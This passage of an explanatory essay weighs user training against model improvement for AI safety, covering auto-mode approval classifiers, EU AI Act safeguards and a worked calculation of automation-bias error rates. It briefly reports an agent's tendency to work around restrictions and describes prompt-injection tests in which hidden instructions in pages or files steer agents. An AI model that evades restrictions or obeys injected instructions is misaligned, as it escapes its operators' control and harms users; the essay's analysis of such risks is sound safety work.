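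Being able to undo an action matters most when the other checks have failed. Programmers can usually restore earlier versions of their code, and an operator can back up a database before the agent touches it. Auto mode now checks for unsaved work before allowing a command that could discard it. But nobody can recall a leaked password or an email to customers. Operators could therefore let an agent work freely on copies and require approval for actions that they cannot undo or that affect outsiders. People would then see far fewer requests and should be more likely to read each one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

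A stop button helps only if someone uses it in time, and the 737 MAX crews had only a few seconds. Operators can automate part of the stopping. Auto mode returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session. Rules like this can catch an agent that keeps attempting blocked actions, but not one that does serious damage with its first unauthorised action.

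Operators can teach their staff all of these habits, and doing so would probably prevent more harm than teaching them to read permission requests. But it wouldn't change the agent's tendency to work around restrictions. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described changes to containment and monitoring, new practices for outside evaluators, and research on how the misaligned behaviour arises. Fortune reports that the company is also modifying Claude's training to make such behaviour less likely.

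One test allows a rough comparison between adding a check and changing the model. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to measure prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. With no permission checks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the attacker's instructions in 19.03% of attempts. OpenAI's automatic reviewer reduced this to 5.83%. Anthropic's latest models averaged 0.09% with their checks switched off. The attacks had been developed against an older Claude model, which should if anything have made them work better on Claude. However, Anthropic paid for the test, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. For this kind of attack, an operator may reduce the risk more by choosing a resistant model than by adding another layer of approval.

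## Where EU law places training among the safeguards

Since at least the 1990s, safety engineers have tried to remove a danger through design first, then added protection against whatever danger remains, and informed and trained users last. Choosing a model that resists attacks before adding approvals follows this order. The EU's AI Act applies the same order to AI systems it classes as high-risk. The Act also requires employers to support their staff's AI literacy. That duty is already in force, but the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

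### The order in safety engineering

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, puts "inherently safe design" first, guards and protective devices second, and information for users third. It uses this order because a safe design will probably stay effective, whereas guards can break or be bypassed and users may ignore information.

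ISO/IEC does not accept information as a substitute for safe design or guards, because a warning label protects only those who read and obey it. A paper shredder with a slot too narrow for fingers protects everyone, including a child who cannot read. A cover that switches off the motor when opened works until someone tapes down the switch.

*System Safety* (2012), a US Department of Defense standard for military equipment, lists five steps in order of decreasing effectiveness. The table applies them to a coding agent that an online shop might use to fix its payment software.

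| Step in the military standard | Example for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Choose a design without the hazard | The agent can reach only a copy of the customer database |
| Change the design to make harm rarer or less severe | The model's developer trains it to stop at restrictions |
| Add engineered features or devices | A classifier blocks commands that delete payments |
| Add warning devices | An alert appears before a deletion |
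| Add signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Staff learn to read permission requests |

The standard also limits how much credit engineers can give to training. They rate each hazard by its severity and probability, and no amount of training can lower the probability rating to "eliminated", the lowest level. If a hazard could kill someone, cause permanent disability or cost at least $1 million, engineers should avoid relying on the last step alone. An earlier version, the Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, was stricter and required a waiver before a warning or other written advice could be the only protection against a hazard in the two most severe categories. Boeing went against this order of steps when it relied on pilots to correct a 737 MAX fault that its engineers could have removed by changing the software, as they later did.

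AcqNotes, a reference site on US defence procurement, lists human error and staff turnover as weaknesses of procedures and training. Turnover is easy to overlook with AI courses. A hospital that trains all its doctors in January will employ some untrained ones by December, but correcting the model also protects the patients of doctors who arrive later.

The case for putting design first is somewhat weaker for AI models than for shredders. A shredder's narrow slot stays narrow, but an update can make a model's behaviour worse, as OpenAI's April 2025 update did when it made GPT-4o more sycophantic. Developers therefore have to test a model again after every change. This doesn't justify relying on user training instead, because an update can also introduce errors that users have never practised catching.

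ISO/IEC adds that training often controls risks better at work, where an employer can require it, than at home. A hospital can make its doctors attend a course, but the developer of a public chatbot cannot make its users attend one.

### The same order in Article 9(5)

EU law applied this order to medical devices before it regulated AI. *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) requires manufacturers to reduce risks "in the following order of priority": safe design, then protective measures such as alarms, then safety information and, where appropriate, training for users.

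The AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals and employers, who use them in their work. Under Article 9(5), which the European Commission's *Article 9* page reproduces, the provider of a high-risk system must take three kinds of measures:

1. eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as this is technically feasible;
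2. where appropriate, add mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate;
3. give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training.

Article 9(5) does not include the words "order of priority", so the ranking depends on the conditions attached to the first two steps. A provider could hardly argue that a training course excuses it from making a feasible change to the model. It is less clear whether training may replace a control measure in the second step, because a provider is required to add such a measure only "where appropriate".

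Software that rates job applicants, which the Act generally treats as high-risk, illustrates the three steps. The dashboard in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment underrated an applicant because it did not recognise an academic title. A provider with this problem would first have to make the software recognise more titles, if feasible. The provider could then have it refer applicants with unfamiliar titles to a person, and finally tell recruiters about the weakness. In the experiment, a similar warning did not significantly improve choices.

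Providers must also consider how much knowledge, experience and training they can expect deployers to have, so they cannot assume ideal users and then blame people for falling short of that.

The Act is vague about how far a provider must reduce risk. The Commission's 2021 draft required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" through design. The final text requires them to do what is technically feasible. It also requires the remaining risk to be acceptable but doesn't define "acceptable". Legal scholars disagree about whether providers may weigh the cost of a safeguard against its benefit. If they may, some will argue that a cheap training course for users is enough when retraining the model would be expensive. Article 9 also covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or development, or by providing technical information.

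### Human oversight under Articles 14 and 26

Training matters more in the Act's rules on human oversight. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, particularly where risks persist despite the other safeguards. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, overrule that output and stop the system. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names.

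Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since Skitka's students still followed 43% of the aid's wrong instructions right after a lesson on it. A provider could add a paragraph about the bias to the manual and claim that it had made overseers aware. That would not make their oversight effective, which Article 14 also requires, but an inspector might struggle to prove that the oversight was ineffective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily deal with a requirement of this kind.

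Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, warns in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once someone is watching it. Article 14 could encourage this mistake if companies treat having an overseer as proof that a system is safe.

The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces in camera footage to a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities. People checking separately should do better than those who shared a cockpit in Skitka's experiments, unless the match is convincing enough to mislead both.

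Article 26(2), on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. A nurse who recognises a wrong recommendation may still need permission to overrule it and enough time to examine it, and training cannot provide either. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies often point to an organisational chart as evidence of oversight and assume it is enough.

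Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. One attentive user's report could lead to a correction for all users, much as users' complaints helped to expose the update that made GPT-4o flatter people, which OpenAI rolled back.

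### The 2026 amendment

The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is much broader than these rules because it covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and national market surveillance authorities enforce it, according to the European Commission. The original wording, in the European Commission's *Article 4*, required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure "to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf.

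In November 2025 the Commission proposed to replace this mandatory duty, as Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms* reports. The final law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the duty but softened it. Providers and deployers must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records the June vote as 423 in favour and 57 against, with 174 abstentions, and the law entered into force on 27 July.

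The amendment also postponed the high-risk rules without changing the wording of Articles 9, 14 and 26. For most stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products such as medical devices that already fall under certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules will cover it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

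In the amendment's recitals, EU lawmakers say that technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready in time, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. This reason for the delay is practical, since providers would otherwise have had to meet the requirements without agreed ways of showing that they had done so. But employers now have to support training at least 16 months before providers have to follow the order of safeguards that puts design first.

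### Arguments about the softer literacy duty

The lawmakers argue that a strict duty does not suit every organisation and burdens small companies most. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements and a bank that uses AI to assess loans need different training. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, likewise notes that no single solution suits every organisation. Organisations can choose their own methods and do not need standardised courses, outside certificates or an AI officer.

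Research on training also supports the softer duty. A strict requirement would probably have led companies to buy courses and keep test results, neither of which shows that staff catch more errors. At UC San Diego Health, employees who had recently completed the compulsory security course clicked on phishing links about as often as other employees. Under the softer duty, a company could spend the same money on practice with planted errors.

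However, a company could also show its staff a short video and do nothing more. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) describes the new duty as requiring no specific outcome, so a regulator would find it hard to object to a weak course. This matters most for ordinary chatbots at work, because the high-risk rules do not protect their users. In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German education platform AI Campus welcomes lawmakers' decision to adjust the duty instead of removing it, but the platform offers AI courses and so has an interest in keeping the duty.

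Employers still have some legal reasons to train their staff. According to the Bundesnetzagentur, a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm, so companies should document their training and regularly evaluate whether it works. Deployers of high-risk systems will also have to meet the stricter requirements of Article 26(2).

The change is probably smaller than both sides suggest. The old Article 4 required only a best effort, and AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, explained that it did not oblige employers to measure their staff's knowledge. Neither version required anyone to check how many errors trained staff accept. A hospital that gave its doctors the 20-hour course from the Pakistan trial would probably have complied with either version, even though wrong recommendations still misled doctors who had taken the course.

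### What the law leaves open

The high-risk rules do not set a standard for how effective training must be either. Providers must test their systems against metrics and probability thresholds they define in advance, but the Act requires no threshold for the pass-through rate. A provider could comply by measuring only the model's accuracy, without testing whether overseers would catch its mistakes.

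The Commission has to issue guidelines on Articles 9, 14 and 26, and these could close part of the gap. For example, the Commission could use them to ask providers to plant errors in realistic tasks and report how many of those errors trained overseers catch and how often the overseers reject correct output. The technical standards still in preparation could include the same request.

The order of safeguards in Article 9 also does not cover every chatbot or agent, since whether it applies depends mainly on a system's purpose and how people use it. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with one that ranks job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. A polyp detector is a medical device, so the 2017 regulation already requires its manufacturer to put design first. A general chatbot is probably not a medical device, even when a doctor asks it about a patient.

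Other parts of the Act do apply to general chatbots. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, and those with the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, but these duties do not rank design above training. Since August 2026, providers have also had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI. Such a label had no measurable effect in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment on flattery, though the rule is mainly meant to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a human.

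An employer can also turn an ordinary system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose. An employer that uses a general agent to screen job applicants, for example, can legally become the provider and have to reduce risks through design, even though it cannot retrain the model. Under the amended Article 25, the original developer must then help with documentation, known failures and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

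## How much risk training removes: a worked calculation

Neither safety engineering nor EU law gives an employer a way to calculate whether a training course would prevent more harm than a better model. One formula allows a rough comparison:

expected harm = decisions × AI error rate × pass-through rate × harm per error

Expected harm is an average over many decisions. Training users lowers the pass-through rate. Work on the model mainly lowers the error rate, but it can also lower the harm per error. For example, an agent that asks before deleting anything does less damage when it misunderstands its task.

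Researchers have to measure the pass-through rate while people use the AI, because wrong advice can make people miss problems they would otherwise have noticed, as it did in Lyell and colleagues' experiment.

### Training compared with a better model

Suppose an organisation's staff make a million decisions with an AI system that is wrong 2% of the time, and so makes 20,000 errors. In Skitka's experiment, people with normal training followed 64% of the aid's wrong instructions, and people who had heard the lesson on automation bias followed 43.2%. At those rates, staff with normal training would follow the system in 12,800 of its errors, and staff who had taken the lesson would follow it in 8,640. A developer could achieve the same reduction without the lesson by cutting the system's error rate to about 1.35%.

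| Measure | AI error rate | Pass-through rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training only | 2% | 64% | 12,800 |
| Lesson on automation bias | 2% | 43.2% | about 8,630 |
| Better model | 1.35% | 64% | about 8,640 |
| Lesson and better model | 1.35% | 43.2% | about 5,830 |

This comparison favours the lesson because it assumes that every AI error is a wrong instruction. The lesson did not reduce omission errors, which people made in about 31% of the cases where the aid missed an event. If half of the 20,000 AI errors were missed events, the lesson would reduce the number of human errors from about 9,480 to 7,400, a cut of 22% instead of 33%. A better model could reduce both kinds of error. The lesson's benefit would shrink further if some staff skipped it or forgot it.

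Other training might do much better. If it cut the pass-through rate by three-quarters, from 64% to 16%, only 3,200 errors would get through, and a developer would have to cut the model's error rate to 0.5% to match it. Practice with false diagnoses produced a reduction of about that size in one Berlin experiment, but the estimate is rough and covers only the kind of failure the students had seen in practice.

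### Do people check a more reliable system less?

So far, the calculation assumes that people catch the same share of errors however often the AI is wrong. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* by asking people to look for a T among similar shapes. A simulated model drew a box around the shape it identified as the T. In one experiment, 208 people worked with models that were right between 50% and 95% of the time. Their own accuracy rose from 87% with the worst model to 97% with the best, compared with 80% for people who worked without a model.

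However, they caught a smaller share of the better models' mistakes. When a model that was right 70% of the time missed a T, people found it 66% of the time. With a model that was right 90% of the time, they found it 52% of the time. Fewer errors still remained with the better model, because it missed only four targets in 120 images, and the average person also missed about two of those. The worse model missed 12, and the average person also missed about four of them.

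The difference between 66% and 52% is uncertain because each person saw only four missed targets with the better model. Matzen and colleagues found clearer evidence that people overlooked wrongly placed boxes more often with the most accurate model, even though they only had to look inside the box. Their later experiments gave mixed results. In one, people caught more false boxes when the model was more accurate.

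Other experiments suggest that the effect is real but depends on the task. *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems* (Bailey and Scerbo, 2007) found in two flight simulations that people trusted more reliable systems more and monitored them less well. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose uncrewed vehicles for missions with the help of an automated adviser. When the adviser showed its calculations in detail, people rejected 76% of its wrong recommendations if it was 65% reliable, but only 65% if it was 90% reliable. When it showed less detail, reliability made no measurable difference.

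Workload matters too. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulator while an automated system monitored for malfunctions. After about 20 minutes, people noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it changed every ten minutes. When monitoring the system was their only task, people detected failures very well at any level of reliability.

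Even people who keep checking may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people missed a larger share of targets when targets were less common. Combining several people's judgements did not remove this effect, because rarity had biased them all in the same direction. Teaching people to trust AI less would probably not fix this.

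### Fewer errors, but people rarely catch them

Suppose the developer reduces the error rate from 2% to 0.2%, and people then check so little that the pass-through rate rises to 90%. The system makes 2,000 errors in a million decisions, and 1,800 get through, compared with 8,630 when users are trained but the model is unchanged. Even if people stopped checking completely, only 2,000 errors would get through, so a tenfold improvement in the model would still be better than this training.

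A small improvement in the AI system could backfire, though. If the error rate falls from 2% to 1.5% but the pass-through rate rises from 64% to 90%, the number of errors that get through increases from 12,800 to 13,500. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) derives a similar result from a mathematical model. A more capable system helps people who judge its ability correctly, but people who overestimate it may reduce their own effort so much that results get worse over some range of capability. This suggests that training people to judge a system correctly may be particularly valuable after a modest upgrade.

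Users also learn less from a very reliable system. At an error rate of 0.2%, someone who consults the system 40 times a day encounters an error about every two and a half working weeks. If they catch one in ten, they notice one about every six months, so they get few reminders to check.

*The Institutional Window* (2026) models people as gaining skill when they diagnose the AI's failures and losing it when they let the AI decide. If keeping their skill requires them to do 90% of cases without decisive help from the AI, halving the AI's failure rate raises that share to about 95%. The figures depend on assumptions about how fast people learn and forget, but the model explains why an organisation may need more deliberate practice as its AI improves.

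The number of decisions can change as well. If an organisation uses a better system three times as often and the error rate only halves, the system makes 30,000 errors instead of 20,000. At a pass-through rate of 64%, 19,200 would get through. But if staff only have time to check as many answers as before, two-thirds of the answers go unchecked and about 26,400 errors get through. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that even well-motivated supervisors face this limit. Training might help them check a little faster, but it doesn't give them more time.

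### When checking pays

People who check a reliable system less are not necessarily being careless. A check costs time on every answer, but it prevents harm only if the answer is wrong and the person notices. It is therefore worthwhile when:

error rate × chance of catching the error × harm > cost of checking

Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches 60% of errors, and each missed error takes ten hours to fix. At an error rate of 2%, a check saves 7.2 minutes on average, so it is worth doing. At 0.2%, it saves less than a minute. The break-even error rate is about 1.4%. But if each missed error took 100 hours to fix, the check would be worth doing even at 0.2%.

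A course that taught people to check everything could therefore waste a lot of time. With the 0.2% system, checking a million answers would take about 83,000 hours and save 12,000. People might also reject correct answers. If they rejected 1% of them, they would discard almost 10,000 while catching 1,200 wrong ones.

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) extends this reasoning to how long to check. In one example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Catching an error therefore saves 590 minutes. Each minute of checking is less likely to find an error than the one before, so checking is worthwhile only if the first minute is, which requires an error rate above 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%.

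Above that threshold, an ideal worker who knows the error rate checks until only about 0.85% of all answers contain an error they missed. The worker therefore misses about 42% of errors when the AI is wrong 2% of the time and 85% when it is wrong 1% of the time. Halving the error rate saves the worker time but does not reduce the number of missed errors. Making checks quicker, for instance by linking each figure to its source, does reduce that number.

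This model describes an ideal worker, and Lijo tested parts of it only on AI reviewers, which tended to check everything or nothing. It still explains how a better AI could leave the harm unchanged even if everyone judges its reliability correctly.

Workers rarely know the true error rate. In Lijo's example, an organisation would need to check 352 answers of the same kind and find no errors before it could be 95% confident that the rate was below the threshold. When a system has a high error rate, a worker who thinks it is ten times more reliable than it is loses an average of 33.5 minutes per task, while one who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses only about seven. When the error rate is unknown, training should therefore encourage people to check too much rather than too little.

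Workers may also overestimate their chance of catching an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a study in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing defects. They ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal the defects. Training could help by teaching better checks, even if people spend no more time on them.

The person who checks an AI's answer is often not the one harmed if it is wrong. Checking a diagnosis takes a doctor five minutes and may spare a patient harm, so it may be worthwhile for the hospital but not for a doctor who is judged on speed. Paying people for accuracy works badly when the AI is already very accurate. With the system that errs 0.2% of the time, catching 60% of the errors raises a person's accuracy only from 99.8% to 99.92%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if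 pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping people checking grows without limit as the AI improves. An employer could instead plant errors and reward people for finding them.

### Where the formula breaks down

A check is useless if the user cannot recognise a wrong answer. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), on university mathematics, distinguishes easy, limited checks from those that require competence in the whole subject. A student can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, but has to understand a proof to find a flaw in it. If the chance of catching an error is zero, checking never meets the break-even condition, however severe the harm. The user would do better to ask an expert or not rely on the answer.

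The calculation also assumes that a pass-through rate measured on one set of errors applies to the next. This assumption fails if the model's training has made its errors more convincing, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. It also fails for agent actions that nobody reviews, where every error gets through.

Counting errors one by one can also hide the danger of a fault that many users share. Suppose a chatbot gives 8,630 voters the wrong election date. If those voters are scattered across a country, the error is unlikely to change any result, but if they all live in one county, it could decide a local election. The formula gives the same total in both cases unless the harm per error depends on how many people are affected in the same place.

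A shared model also removes some of the protection of a second opinion. Suppose three hospitals use separate models that are each wrong 2% of the time, and the errors are unrelated. All three would be wrong about the same patient in eight cases in a million. If they shared one model that always gave the same answer, all three would be wrong in 2% of cases. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with formalising this concern. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), their work also showed that a shared system can look best to each organisation and still make society worse off.

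Real models fall somewhere between these extremes. Separate models also make some of the same mistakes because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) warns that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects. Using another AI as a checker may not solve the problem either because, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out, a checker with the same weaknesses as the system it checks can create false confidence.

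However, if all 20,000 errors come from one shared fault, the developer can remove them all with one correction. Users can help by reporting the fault. At a pass-through rate of 43.2%, about 11,400 people would notice it, and if one in a thousand reported it, the developer would receive about 11 reports. Without the lesson on automation bias, the developer would still receive about seven. Provided the developer reads the reports, training therefore matters less for discovering a widespread fault than for protecting each user from it.

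Rare catastrophes are harder to include because nobody can measure their probability well. Rushby's *Reliability of Monitored Systems* explains that engineers can measure software failure rates by random testing down to about one in 10,000. Demonstrating a rate of one in a billion would take 114,000 years of testing. Even a million decisions without a catastrophe would show only that the rate was probably below three in a million, so a system that makes a billion decisions a year could still cause up to 3,000 catastrophes a year. The pass-through rate would be just as uncertain, since users would have had no such failures to catch.

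### Faults that nobody has found

The best argument for training is that developers cannot deliberately correct a fault they do not know about, but an attentive user may still catch the errors it causes. Suppose known faults cause 15,000 of the 20,000 errors and unknown faults cause the other 5,000. If the developer corrects every known fault, 3,200 errors still get past staff with normal training. The lesson on automation bias could reduce that to about 2,160. Training without those corrections would let far more errors through.

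*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) offers some support for this argument. It simulates using AI to find payment errors in SNAP, the US food assistance programme. When the AI flagged 60% of the errors it could in principle detect, 17 jurisdictions reached their target if they reviewed only its flags, and 25 did if they also carried out ordinary human review. When it flagged all of them, the numbers were 21 and 27. The combined approach depended less on the AI because reviewers could also find errors it had not flagged. But the result comes from assumed success rates, and it supports keeping independent human review more directly than it supports courses about AI.

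The protection that training gives against unknown faults depends on what it teaches. The Berlin experiments suggest that practice with known faults may do little to help users catch new ones. A habit of comparing answers with an independent source should carry over better, because the user does not need to know what the fault looks like. Researchers could test this by training people on some kinds of AI error and measuring how many errors of other kinds they catch.
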